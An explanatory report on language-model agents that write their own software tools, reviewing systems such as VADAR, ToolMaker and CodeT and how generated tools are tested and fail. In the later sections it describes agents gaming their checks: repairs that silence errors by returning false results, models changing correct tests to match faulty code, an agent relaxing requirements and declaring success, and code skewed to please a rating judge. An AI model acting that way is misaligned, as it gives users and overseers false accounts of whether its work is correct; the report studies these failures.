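# AI agents that write their own tools: how the code is tested and what can go wrong

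## What it means for an agent to write its own tools

In tool creation, a language model writes new software functions that it or another model can then call. These models are agents, meaning that they run in a loop, choosing an action, receiving its result and continuing. For example, an agent asked why a program crashes might list the files in a folder, open one, run the program, read the error message and open another file.

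Every one of those actions goes through a tool, which is a function that the agent can call by name with arguments. For example, the call `read_file("report.txt")` returns the text of a file. The model only produces text. A surrounding program detects the call in that text, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input. In most agents, a human developer wrote these functions beforehand. A synthesised tool is one whose code a language model wrote instead.

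A tool's signature is its name, parameters, types and description, which tell a caller how to use it. The implementation is the code that does what the signature describes. Strands Agents' *Meta-Tooling Example*, a documentation page for a software kit for building agents, shows a signature in a form that a model can read, with a name, a one-sentence description, and a list of parameters with their types. An agent often picks a tool by reading only its signature, so a wrong description can lead it to misuse the tool even if the code is correct.

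### A small tool in full

Suppose a user wants to know whether a supplier delivered within ten working days, and the agent has no tool for dates. It might write this Python function:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

def count_working_days(start: date, end: date) -> int:
    """Count the days from start to end, both included,
    that fall on Monday to Friday."""
    count = 0
    day = start
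    while day <= end:
        if day.weekday() < 5:
            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

The signature is the line that begins with `def` and the description in triple quotation marks. Everything below that is the implementation. The function starts on the first date and moves forward one day at a time. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday, so a number below 5 means a weekday.

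A unit test is a short program that runs a function on a chosen input and checks the result. The agent might write two:

```python
def test_full_week():
    assert count_working_days(date(2026, 12, 7), date(2026, 12, 13)) == 5

def test_weekend_only():
    assert count_working_days(date(2026, 12, 12), date(2026, 12, 13)) == 0
```

The range in `test_full_week` runs from Monday 7 December 2026 to Sunday, so it should give 5. The other range holds only a Saturday and a Sunday. The function passes both tests, but neither includes a public holiday. It counts Friday 25 December 2026 as a working day, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. The description covers Monday to Friday and contains nothing about holidays, but many people who read only the name would expect the function to exclude Christmas Day.

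An agent can try out its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Outside a sandbox, a function for deleting temporary files could do a lot of harm if the model specified the wrong folder, while a date counter could do little. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ToolMaker that does all its work inside a Docker container, a self-contained software environment cut off from the host computer. ToolMaker can also return the container to an earlier saved state when an attempt goes wrong.

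If the agent keeps `count_working_days`, it stores the function in a tool library, a collection of tools that it or other agents made earlier and that it can retrieve. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built such a library for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The library holds programs with names like `craftStoneShovel()` and `combatZombieWithSword()`, and for each new task the agent retrieves the five whose descriptions fit best.

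The function may be useful to other agents too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which programs offer tools to agents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched it in November 2024. Each service offers its functions through an MCP server, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. If `count_working_days` had its own MCP server, agents could use it even if their developers had never seen the code.

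### Throwaway code, kept tools and prepared libraries

Most of the code that agents write never becomes a tool. An agent asked how many working days there are in March can write a few lines of code, run them, read the answer and never use them again. In a common form of this, which researchers call program-of-thought, the model reasons by writing a program and takes the program's output as its answer. Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) object in *CREATOR* that such code leaves nothing that anyone can reuse or test. However, because the code is discarded, a bug in it affects only one answer.

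An agent may write a function in the middle of a task and keep it for later use. *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose every action is a piece of Python. Whenever that code defines a new function, the function is added to a store that the agent can search on later tasks. A bug in a stored function recurs each time the agent calls it, possibly months later and in a task that has little to do with the original one.

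Building a library of tools before deployment separates making the tools from using them. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a strong, expensive model writes one function for each type of task, working from a handful of examples with solutions. A cheaper model then calls that function to answer all further questions of that type. This separation gives a person at least a chance to read the code before it is used.

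These practices overlap, and researchers classify them differently. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) classes CREATOR as one-off generation, although Qian and colleagues gave reusability as one of its design aims. DynaSaur gathers functions as it works, but for the main experiment Nguyen and colleagues let it gather them on one set of questions and froze the store before the test, so they measured a prepared library. Cai and colleagues also propose a third model, a dispatcher, which identifies requests that no existing tool fits and saves them until there are enough to make a new one, so the library keeps growing after deployment.

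### Why people do it

The usual argument for letting agents write their own tools is that no developer can foresee every tool they will need. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers must list and program all of a conventional agent's actions in advance, which is manageable in a closed simulation but takes too much work in the real world. Wölflein and colleagues make the same case for medicine and the life sciences, where the tools are numerous and highly specialised. They cite an agent that trained a standard neural network to classify pathology images. Specialists would have used one of the large models built for pathology, which are better suited to the task, but nobody had turned one into a tool for that agent.

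An agent may also write a tool because the same kind of task keeps coming up. Cai and colleagues give the example of finding a meeting time that suits everyone, which the cheap models of 2023 often got wrong and the strong ones solved but were expensive to run. A function that intersects the free intervals in people's calendars can solve the problem each time it comes up. They compare the result to a cache, which stores earlier answers so that a system doesn't have to compute them again. An ordinary cache helps only when someone sends nearly the same text twice, whereas a stored function also works for a different meeting with different people.

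If making a tool costs *M*, solving one instance without it costs *w*, and solving one instance with it costs *u*, the tool pays for itself after *M*/(*w* − *u*) uses. If *M* is 100 cents, *w* is 6 cents and *u* is 1 cent, that takes 20 uses. A tool that is never reused only adds cost, so the financial case for making tools depends on how often agents reuse them.

Code also behaves more predictably than a model's free text. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) notes that a model uses far more computation to sort a list by writing it out word by word than a sorting program would, and that many applications need the repeatability of code. But repeatable code can be wrong every time, as when `count_working_days` counts Christmas Day as a working day. Qian and colleagues also thought that separating the general method from the particular numbers would prevent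 errors. For example, a model can write a general solver for three equations in three unknowns without considering the numbers, then supply them when it calls the solver.

### A short history

Three groups came up with the idea at about the same time in 2023. Wang and colleagues released Voyager in May. Its novelty was that the agent stored each program that had worked and wrote more complex programs that called the simpler ones. Qian and colleagues published CREATOR the same month, and it separated writing a general tool from deciding how to apply it. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, which also circulated in 2023 and appeared at a conference the following year, introduced the division of labour between an expensive model that makes the tools and a cheaper one that uses them.

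DynaSaur (November 2024) lets an agent go beyond a fixed set of actions. The agent starts with some human-written tools, such as a web browser, and can write any other action it needs as a Python function.

Earlier systems wrote their tools from scratch, which kept the tools simple. ToolMaker, from February 2025, instead starts from a scientific paper and its published code. It installs the code and its dependencies, then writes a function that lets an agent use it. Alita, also from 2025, brought MCP into tool-writing. According to *Phronix* (2026), Alita gives a general-purpose agent very little at the outset and lets it construct, refine and reuse MCP servers based on open-source software.

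Lu and colleagues followed in January 2026 with Test-Time Tool Evolution, where "test time" means when the system is answering questions. Their agent can begin with an empty library and fill it while it solves scientific problems. It breaks new tools into smaller functions and discards little-used ones when the library grows too large. *Phronix*, from October 2026, divides what an agent learns into executable tools, for behaviour that should be the same every time, and written guidance, which it calls skills, for judgement that depends on context.

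Wölflein and colleagues used GPT-4o for ToolMaker's model calls, and Nguyen and colleagues ran DynaSaur on GPT-4o and its smaller version. Those models were only months old at the time, though much stronger ones have since replaced them. Lu and colleagues reported their main results in 2026 with an already dated model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Cai and colleagues had used as the cheap assistant three years before.

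### What is in use now

The Strands Agents documentation describes creating tools at runtime as a feature. The developer gives an agent an editor for writing code files, a shell for running commands, and `load_tool`, which adds a Python file to the tools the agent can call. In the worked example, a user asks for a tool that counts the characters in a text, and the agent writes, loads and uses it in one session. The documentation mentions automated testing of new tools only as a possible extension. The example's printed output is wrong. The sample sentence, "Hello, Strands! How are you today?", has 34 characters, including three punctuation marks, but the output gives 35 and four. The code on the page would return the right numbers, so the output cannot have come from running that code on the sentence as printed.

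The larger products have mostly settled on a looser format called a skill, which is a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts for the agent to run. In a skill, only scripts written by a model resemble synthesised tools. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and said it hoped agents would one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already does part of this. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a user can have the agent check a change by building and running the program. If the agent has no recorded procedure for this, it works one out and saves what worked as a skill, which later runs and other agents follow. Another command gets a project running from a clean environment and saves the install commands, settings and launch script. Anthropic also tells developers who let agents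 run code against MCP servers that an agent can save working code as a function and build up a toolbox over time.

OpenAI offers a built-in skill creator in both ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. The creator asks whether a new skill should include scripts; according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the default is instructions alone. OpenAI's *Build skills* tells authors to leave out a script wherever instructions and existing tools can do the job reliably. It also recommends testing the skill on representative requests, including some that should not trigger it. Anthropic has extended its skill creator to help authors write tests and run benchmarks. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* explains that most authors are subject experts, not engineers, and had no way to tell whether a skill still worked with a new model.

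Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, leaves more of the initiative to the agent. According to Nous Research's *Work with skills*, the agent can create and update skills itself, and after solving a hard problem it may offer to save the approach for next time. A skill takes effect once it is in the right folder, with no registration. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes an optional check that users can switch on to approve what the agent writes there.

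## How a tool is written: signature, code and repair

An agent that lacks a tool has to turn a loosely worded need into a signature, write the code, and repair it when it fails. Most systems mix these steps, but VADAR gives each one to a separate component, which makes it a good example to follow. Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues built VADAR to answer questions about sizes and positions in images, and describe it in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (2025). One of their questions gives the height of the front chair in a photograph as 6 metres and asks for the height of the table.

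### VADAR from start to finish

VADAR begins with a few functions that its developers supplied, most of which wrap an existing vision model. For example, `loc` finds an object in the image, `depth` estimates how far away a point is, and `vqa` sends GPT-4o a question about an object's colour or material.

A model called the Signature Agent then reads 15 questions without their answers and proposes signatures, but no code, for functions that would help with similar questions. It also receives descriptions of existing functions so that it doesn't propose them again. The Implementation Agent writes the Python code for one signature at a time, and it receives all the other signatures so that its code can call those functions. The "Test Agent" is just a Python interpreter. It runs each new function on placeholder inputs, which shows whether the code runs but not whether its answers are right.

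In plain pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
library    = functions supplied by the developers
signatures = SignatureAgent(15 questions without answers, library)

for each signature s that is not yet in library:
    build(s)

build(s):
    code  = ImplementationAgent(s, all other signatures)
    error = run code in Python on placeholder inputs
    if there is no error:
        add code to library
    else if s has already failed 5 times:
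        give up on s
    else:
        count one more failure for s
        if error is "function u does not exist":
            build(u)
        build(s)    # try again, using the error message
```

Suppose the Signature Agent proposes `get_color`, `find_objects_by_color`, `count_objects_left_of` and `is_left_of`, in that order. VADAR writes the first two without errors. The code for `count_objects_left_of` calls `is_left_of`, which doesn't exist yet, so Python reports an undefined function. VADAR writes `is_left_of` and then returns to `count_objects_left_of`. This order is called depth-first because the system follows a chain of missing functions to its end before returning to the start.

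If two functions call each other, neither can be finished first. VADAR deletes both after five attempts, though Marsili and colleagues rarely saw this happen. VADAR counts a missing function as a failed attempt, just as it counts a bug, so a function that depends on several unwritten ones has fewer attempts left for its own mistakes.

Once the library is ready, a Program Agent takes one question at a time, makes a plan and writes a short program that calls the library. Python runs the program on the image, and the agent rewrites it up to five times if it produces an error. In a timing test with ten questions, described in the supplement to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (2025), the signatures took about 21 seconds and the code took 37. Writing and running the program for a single question took another 42 seconds.

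Marsili and colleagues used GPT-4o for all the agents. They tested VADAR on questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, from CLEVR, and questions about real scenes, from Omni3D-Bench, which they made. They compared VADAR with ViperGPT and VisProg, which write programs using a fixed set of human-made functions, and with GPT-4o answering directly.

| System | CLEVR (1,155 questions) | Omni3D-Bench (500 questions) |
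|---|---|---|
| VADAR | 53.6% | 40.4% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 26.7% |
| VisProg | 31.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 58.4% | 42.9% |

VADAR did much better than the systems with fixed functions, but GPT-4o did slightly better than VADAR without writing any code. Many of VADAR's errors came from the vision models. When Marsili and colleagues replaced those models with the true scene data, VADAR's accuracy on CLEVR rose to 83.0%, compared with 42.6% for ViperGPT and 39.9% for VisProg. The remaining 17% of VADAR's answers were wrong because of errors in the functions or in the programs that called them.

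The evidence that the library itself helps is weaker. On 100 CLEVR questions, an agent that wrote every program from scratch scored 60.7% and VADAR scored 66.7%. Only a little over half of that gain came from the library, and the rest came from examples and extra instructions in the prompts. VADAR's CLEVR score also had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, so chance could explain part of a six-point difference on so few questions.

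VADAR writes each program from the question alone and uses the image only when the program runs. Other systems for the same kind of question let the model look at the image as it works. In *SpatialClaw*, the model writes one block of code at a time, after seeing what the previous blocks returned. *S-Agent 2.0* (2026) gives a general coding agent a fixed toolkit for perception and lets it write any other code it needs.

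### Why the signature comes first

Writing the signatures first lets one function call another that hasn't been written yet. It also requires deciding what a tool is for before the details of one task get into its code. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, used the opposite order. Its pipeline produced working code for particular tasks, and OpenAI's o3 then wrapped that code as 72 MCP tools. From these and 192 tools from existing servers, human reviewers removed duplicates and tools that were useful for only a single task, which left 158 of the 264.

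The signature fixes what a caller can pass in and what the caller expects to get back. For example, `count_working_days` accepts only two dates, so a caller cannot pass in a list of the public holidays when the supplier is closed. The code could only have one country's holidays built in, which would be wrong for a supplier elsewhere.

The tests have the same gap. A model that writes tests from the signature will give the tool two dates and expect it to count every day from Monday to Friday, so the tool passes. To catch the mistake, someone would have to write a test from the user's original request.

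*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example in its instructions for a model that rates tools. The task is to solve polynomial equations, including one of the fifth degree, and the tool is `solve_quadratic_equation(a, b, c)`. The code is tidy and well named, but a fifth-degree equation has up to six coefficients and the signature accepts only three, so no repair to the code could make the tool adequate.

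Human designers make such mistakes too. VisProg's function for finding what is behind an object crops the image to the area above that object. Marsili and colleagues found that, as a result, VisProg's programs often confused "behind" with "above".

### Finding the stage that failed

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, express the two stages as a product of probabilities, where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B:

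P(signature, code | request) = P(signature | request) × P(code | signature)

As a rough guide, if a model designs a suitable signature 80% of the time and then writes correct code for it 80% of the time, it gets both right only 64% of the time.

The equation assumes that the code depends on the request only through the signature. Without that assumption, the last term would be P(code | signature, request). The assumption fits VADAR fairly well, because its Implementation Agent works from the signatures, not the 15 questions, so anything in the questions that the signatures omit is lost. Other systems show the model the request while it writes the code. The code can then handle details that the signature doesn't mention, but later callers who see only the signature won't know about them.

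Separating signature design from coding also helps locate the source of a failure. In Tool-Genesis, a benchmark in which models write MCP servers from a description of what is needed, Xia and colleagues have a model write code both from a reference signature and from one it designed itself. Suppose the code passes 80% of its tests with the reference signature and 50% with the model's own. Then 20 points of the failures come from coding and the other 30 from designing the signature. A developer who knew only the 50% figure might try to improve the wrong stage.

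Tools written outside a benchmark usually have no reference signature, although a developer can write one by hand and ask the model only for the code. Several signatures may also suit the same job, so one that differs from the reference is not always wrong. For example, a tool for delivery deadlines could take two dates and return the number of days between them, or take a date and a number of days and return the deadline.

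### Other ways to write and repair a tool

Test-Time Tool Evolution, ToolMaker and SMITH, the system that Tam and colleagues trained, each start from different material and respond differently to failure.

| System | What goes in | Who sets the signature | What drives repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADAR | 15 questions without answers | A model, before any code exists | Python's error messages |
| Test-Time Tool Evolution | One problem and the existing library | A model, together with the code | Nothing: the system drops a tool that fails |
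| ToolMaker | A task description, a code repository and an example input | A person | A model's assessment of the output and logs |
| SMITH | Four questions with answers | A model, together with the code | Rewards that change how the model writes later tools |

Test-Time Tool Evolution looks for an existing tool before it writes one. It splits a problem into steps and compares each step's description with those of the tools in its library. If no tool matches closely enough, a model writes a new function and a small test example. The function must pass a syntax check, a trial run and a check that it makes sense for the scientific field. The system then splits the function into smaller ones, so that a later problem can use one part without the rest, and stores those that the library lacks.

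In an example from Lu and colleagues, the agent has to find the molar mass of a gas from its density, temperature and pressure. The library could already convert the units but had no function for the volume of one mole, so the model wrote `calculate_molar_volume(pressure_pa, temperature_k)`. The units in the parameter names make it harder to pass in kilopascals by mistake. The code is correct and would return about 137.2 litres, but the published record of the run gives 13.738. The prompt includes an instruction to "simulate" running the function, meaning to predict its output, which may explain the wrong figure. Lu and colleagues also describe actually running the tools in a sandbox.

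When a new tool fails its checks, the system instead reasons through the step directly or writes throwaway code. This keeps known failures out of the library, but it also discards tools that needed only a small correction. Lu and colleagues leave repair loops to future work.

ToolMaker puts much more effort into repair. A person supplies the task, the arguments and an example value for each, so only the second factor in the equation is left to the model. Once an agent has installed the repository and a model has planned and written the function, each round of repair goes like this:

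1. ToolMaker returns its container to the freshly installed state and runs the function on the example input.
2. A model judges whether the result is plausible and whether the logs show errors. If all is well, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, an agent inspects the files that the failed run left behind and looks for the cause.
4. A model rewrites the function and summarises the attempt, so that the next round can learn from it.

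In ToolMaker, unlike in VADAR, an implausible result can trigger a repair even when Python reports no error. In one task, the tool had to train a model to predict a biomarker from pathology slides. ToolMaker took nine rounds to work out that it first had to extract features from the slides. It needed only five when its prompt included a summary of the scientific paper. Wölflein and colleagues had ToolMaker make 15 tools, and 12 of them passed every test that it had not seen while writing them. The tools cost an average of 94 cents each.

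Tam and colleagues instead train the model that writes the tools. They use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely, on a small model with 4 billion parameters. In half of the training tasks, the model sees four solved questions and writes a function with its signature. An evaluator, which is a recent copy of the same model, then tries to answer 16 harder questions with the tool. In the other half, the model uses a tool whose signature it can see but whose code it can't, so it also learns what a caller can and can't work out from a signature. Another reward comes from a judge, a language model that rates the quality of each tool.

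The trained model scored 79.9% on ten kinds of problem absent from its training. Without this training, the same model scored 58.3% with a simple tool-writing prompt and 76.5% with CRAFT, an older and more elaborate procedure. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 76.6% across 25 tasks with the small model's tools and 70.2% with tools it wrote itself.

Tam and colleagues credit the joint training for the improvement, partly because separately trained models for writing and using tools scored only 58.9% on the new problems. But the tool writer in that pair had trained with a different evaluator and had scored 59.4% without the specialist user, so the comparison is not a clean one. Their other results suggest that joint training was not enough by itself:

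| Training | Score on new kinds of problem |
|---|---|
| Writing tools only, with a fixed 4-billion-parameter evaluator | 68.8% |
| Writing and using, with a fixed evaluator | 66.9% |
| Writing and using, with an updated evaluator but no judge | 67.8% |
| Writing and using, with an updated evaluator and a judge | 78.3% |

### Where this stage breaks

**Vague requests.** A request to check whether a supplier delivered within ten working days leaves open whose holidays count and whether the day of the order is included. An agent could ask the user, but models often guess. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to make up plausible values when users left out information that a tool required. The study covered calls to existing tools, but a model can also build such a guess into a new tool.

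Unclear parameters can lead to wrong calls. In *Agent Seer* (2026), a system generated example calls from the specifications of MCP tools, and only 42% of the records had completely correct arguments. Wrong values were the main problem in 223 records, wrong types in 31 and wrong parameter names in 11. The system had particular trouble with optional parameters whose meaning was unclear. A program can check names and types automatically, but a type check won't catch a value given in hours instead of seconds if both have the same type.

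Lu and colleagues' silver-plating example uses the wrong value for the charge. In the problem as printed, a current of 8.46 amperes flows for 8 hours, which is about 243,600 coulombs. The record of the run gives 30,500, the charge for one hour. The agent therefore arrives at 31.6 grams of silver, whereas eight hours would deposit about 272 grams. Python would not report an error in this calculation. The paper's reference answer of 33.98 grams also fits one hour, so Lu and colleagues mark the agent's answer as correct and a competing answer of 285.6 grams as wrong.

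The code can also stop matching its signature. In an early training run, Tam and colleagues' model began to split its code into many helper functions, and eventually the function named in the signature was sometimes missing. The share of tools that failed the basic check for matching names and parameters rose from 2.6% to 23.9% in one training step. The judge had been giving high marks to code with many helpers, and it only halved the score when the named function was missing, whereas the automatic check failed the tool outright. Tam and colleagues recommend that a tool that fails such a check should also get zero from the judge.

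**Missing dependencies.** A tool may need packages, model files or settings that are missing from the machine where it runs. When Wölflein and colleagues gave their 15 tasks to OpenHands, a general programming agent, its installation script crashed in seven of them, so nobody could try the function. ToolMaker records every change its agent makes during installation as a command, so others can rebuild the same environment. A model may also import a package that doesn't exist, which attackers can exploit.

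Finished tools can also fail because they don't match their environment. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes 13 of 125 skill-caused failures to this mismatch, 86 to faults in how the skill carried out the task, and two to the skill being the wrong one for the task.

**Repairs that hide the fault.** Suppose an agent calls `count_working_days` with dates written as text. Python stops with an error, because text has no `weekday` function. A good repair would convert the text into dates. A bad repair would catch the error and return 0:

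```python
try:
    if day.weekday() < 5:
        count += 1
except AttributeError:
    return 0
```

Both repairs remove the error message, but the bad one would lead the agent to conclude that every supplier delivered on time. VADAR's check would accept either repair because it detects only Python errors. ToolMaker's check might flag the zero as implausible, but it can still miss a believable wrong number. One of ToolMaker's tools was supposed to test whether a biomarker predicts how patients fare. After one round of repair, the tool ran and returned the right types of value, but its p-values, which measure statistical significance, were wrong in both hidden trials.

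Feedback from a single example can also leave a fault unfixed. ToolMaker's tool for predicting protein structure passed two of three hidden trials but failed the third, where the sequence had a masked position. The example input had none. When Wölflein and colleagues added a masked position to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all three trials.

More rounds of repair don't always help. ToolMaker never produced a working tool for training nnU-Net, a program that outlines structures in medical images, despite nine rounds with GPT-4o and thirty with o3-mini. Repeated failure may even make the result worse. Pengju Lu (2025) reports in *IACT* that it can lead an agent to relax the task's requirements and count the result as a success, though this report is based on experience with a deployed agent system and includes no measurements.

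## What the acceptance check tests

Most systems that let a model write tools require a tool to pass some check before the agent keeps it. Researchers may report that a tool "passed its tests" whether they only ran the code once or compared its output with answers that people had worked out in advance. How much a pass means depends mainly on where the expected answer came from. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest.

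| Check | Where the expected answer comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run on placeholder inputs | Nowhere: the code only has to finish without an error | Any wrong answer |
| Static rules and a run against stubs | Rules about the form of the code and its output | A wrong answer in the right format |
| Assertions written by a model | The model's reading of the description | A misreading that the code shares |
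| Examples with known answers | Whoever supplied the examples | A fault on inputs unlike the examples |
| Inspection of stored data after each operation | The starting data and the purpose of the operation | An error that the writing and reading tools share |
| Hidden tests written by others | People or programs independent of the tool's author | Cases that the test writers didn't think of |

### Checks that contain no answers

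VADAR's trial run belongs in the first row. It catches mistakes such as misspelled names and missing arguments. As printed, one of the sample functions that Marsili and colleagues put into VADAR's prompt contains such a mistake. It compares two sizes using a variable called `epislon`, which doesn't exist. Python stops with an error only when it reaches the unknown name, so a trial run can miss the same mistake in code that the placeholder inputs don't trigger.

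A trial run can't detect a wrong answer. In one published failure, the question was about "another" object in the scene. VADAR's program ran without an error but didn't exclude the object the question had already mentioned, even though VADAR's instructions for writing functions include a reminder to do so.

Marsili and colleagues chose to check new functions with a Python interpreter because it gives a definite error message that a model can use for repairs. Other systems ask a language model to rate the functions' quality.

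A stricter check adds rules about the form of the code. It may also replace other functions with stubs, which return output of the right shape without doing the work. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (Al Hamidi, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in Dynamic-SAGE, an agent that answers questions about videos. Dynamic-SAGE starts with six functions, including one that finds when an event happens and one that transcribes speech. A model combines these into larger tools before the agent answers any questions.

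The check first examines the code without running it. It rejects code that is not valid Python, uses forbidden imports, lacks required descriptions or has error handlers that are too broad. The last rule would stop a repair that hides every error, but probably not the bad repair to `count_working_days` in the previous section, which caught only one named type of error.

Dynamic-SAGE then runs the tool on placeholder inputs, with stubs in place of the six original functions. The stubs accept the same arguments as the real functions, so the run exposes errors such as a misnamed argument or transcript text passed in place of a media file. Another rule rejects tools written to decide the final answer, because tools are only supposed to return evidence.

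Of 48 proposed tools, six failed these checks. Another 37 passed, but the system dropped them because each combined the same functions in the same way as a tool it had already accepted. That left five. Al Hamidi and colleagues state that the check establishes structural validity, not functional correctness. They did not separately test the five tools against known evidence from real videos. One of them finds the moment when a topic comes up and transcribes the speech there. If its code transcribed the wrong minute, the stub would still return a transcript in the right format, and the tool would pass.

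### The oracle problem

To detect a wrong answer, a test needs a test oracle, which is a source of correct answers to compare against. For a tool that counts the working days between two dates, a program can generate thousands of date pairs in a second, but the test also needs the correct count for each pair, and calculating that count is the tool's whole job. This difficulty is called the oracle problem.

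*DuET* (2026) expresses a common workaround as a formula:

f(d, i) = e(g(d), i)

Here *d* is the task description and *i* is the test input. The function *g* writes a program from the description, *e* runs that program on the input, and the result *f* becomes the expected output. The expected output is only as reliable as the program that *g* wrote. If that program is the tool itself, the test compares the tool's output with itself and always passes. *DuET* reduces the dependence on a single program by also having a model work through pseudocode to predict the output, and taking a weighted vote.

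A model can also write the expected values directly into assertions, as in the two tests for `count_working_days` at the start of this report. This works well for small inputs, because counting the weekdays in a single week is easy. For three years of dates, the model would have to work out the answer without the tool, so tests tend to use small, simple inputs, where even a faulty tool may give the right answer.

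For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, anyone can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order without sorting it. Property-based tests check a program's output against rules like "the list must be in alphabetical order."

When a generated test fails, the fault may be in the code or in the test. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes the tests first and then the code, and it may revise either after a failure. If the tests pass, a prompt suggests adding more, but the model can stop if it is confident in the code. Because the model can revise tests, it can correct a wrong expected value, but it can also change a correct one to match faulty code. Even when every test passes, the code and the tests may contain the same misreading of the task description, because the same model wrote both.

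### Agreement as a substitute for an oracle

If no single program or test is reliable, a system can generate many of each and look for agreement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the same model write up to a thousand programs for a problem, along with a large set of tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It then gives each group a score:

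score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

CodeT picks any program from the group with the highest score. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three programs that are supposed to square a number and five tests. The table fills in their example with concrete programs and values:

| Program | `f(3) == 9` | `f(2) == 4` | `f(0) == 0` | `f(1) == 2` | `f(3) == 6` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
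| `n * n` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `n ** 2` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `2 * n` | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The two correct programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The program that doubles the number passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. Counting passed tests alone would have selected the wrong program, because two of the five tests are incorrect.

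On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, a program chosen at random from those generated by OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was correct 47.0% of the time. This rose to 55.1% when the program was chosen from the largest group with the same outputs, without using the tests' expected answers, and to 65.8% with CodeT. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the problems, so CodeT often failed to pick a correct program even when one was available. On the much harder competition problems in CodeContests, CodeT raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

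Chen and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent samples, and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. An ambiguous request breaks the second assumption. Suppose a model writes ten programs to count working days, and seven include the end date while three leave it out. It also writes ten tests. Four use ranges that end on a weekend, where both kinds of program give the same answer. Another four pass only if the program counts the end date, and the last two pass only if it doesn't. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so the larger group scores 7 × 8 = 56 and the smaller one 3 × 6 = 18. CodeT would therefore choose a program that includes the end date, because the model produced that reading more often, even though the user may have meant the other one.

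Researchers still use the idea. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) also applies it to the tests, using the agreement between programs and tests to discard tests that appear invalid. The main drawback is the computation needed to generate tests. When *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT as a baseline, it allowed up to 500 generated tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval. It lowered the limit to 100 on LiveCodeBench, which has longer problems and solutions, because generating tests took so much computation.

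### Examples with known answers

An oracle can also come from outside the model, from tasks that someone has already solved. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, the tool-making model receives six solved questions of one type. It writes the function from three of them and uses the other three for testing. For each test question, the model works out which arguments to pass, calls the function, and asserts that the result equals the supplied answer.

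If a test fails, the model may correct only the function call in the test, not the function itself, so the tests can't lead to a better function. Cai and colleagues set this rule because the finished calls also serve as worked examples that show the cheaper model how to turn a question into arguments, which they describe as the main use of the testing stage. If the failures continue past a set number of retries, the attempt to make a tool ends. Error messages helped the model correct a mistake in only two of 60 trials.

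The extra questions kept out bad tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all five attempts at each of three harder tasks, mainly because its functions were too narrow and sometimes worked only on the questions it had used to write them. Many of these functions would probably have passed a trial run.

Passing three examples can't establish that a tool is correct, although the next prompt after a pass begins "Success! The function is correct." The published tool for scheduling meetings compares each free slot in one person's calendar with each free slot in the other's, looking for a single overlap that is long enough. If one person's calendar lists 09:00–09:30 and 09:30–10:00 as separate free slots and the other person is free from 09:00 to 10:00, they could meet for an hour, but the tool would find two 30-minute overlaps and report that no time works. Only an example with adjacent slots would expose this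 fault.

The quality of the expected answers also depends on who supplied them. When Cai and colleagues' system saves up requests for a new tool, a powerful model answers them, or a person does if necessary. If the model got some wrong, a correct tool would fail its tests.

### The working-days tool under three checks

The request to check a supplier's ten-day deadline doesn't specify whether the end date counts, so the model has to choose. The original `count_working_days` uses `while day <= end`, which includes the end date, whereas `while day < end` would exclude it.

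The choice can change whether a delivery counts as late. For an order placed on Monday 7 December 2026 and delivered on Monday 21 December, the first version returns 11 and the second returns 10. With a limit of ten days, the delivery is late under the first version and on time under the second. Suppose the user's company has recorded this delivery as on time.

| Check | `while day <= end` | `while day < end` |
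|---|---|---|
| Trial run on 1 and 2 January 2026 | pass | pass |
| The two original tests | pass | pass |
| New assertion: Monday to Friday gives 5 | pass | fail |
| Known answer: the delivery on 21 December was on time | fail | pass |

Both versions pass the trial run, as would a function that always returned 0. They also pass the two original tests, because each test uses a range that ends on a Sunday, which neither version counts as a working day.

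The new assertion does separate the two versions, but the wrong one passes. The function's description includes the words "both included", so a test that a model writes from it will have 5 as the expected result for Monday to Friday. That description was the model's guess about what the user wanted, so the test confirms only that the code matches the guess.

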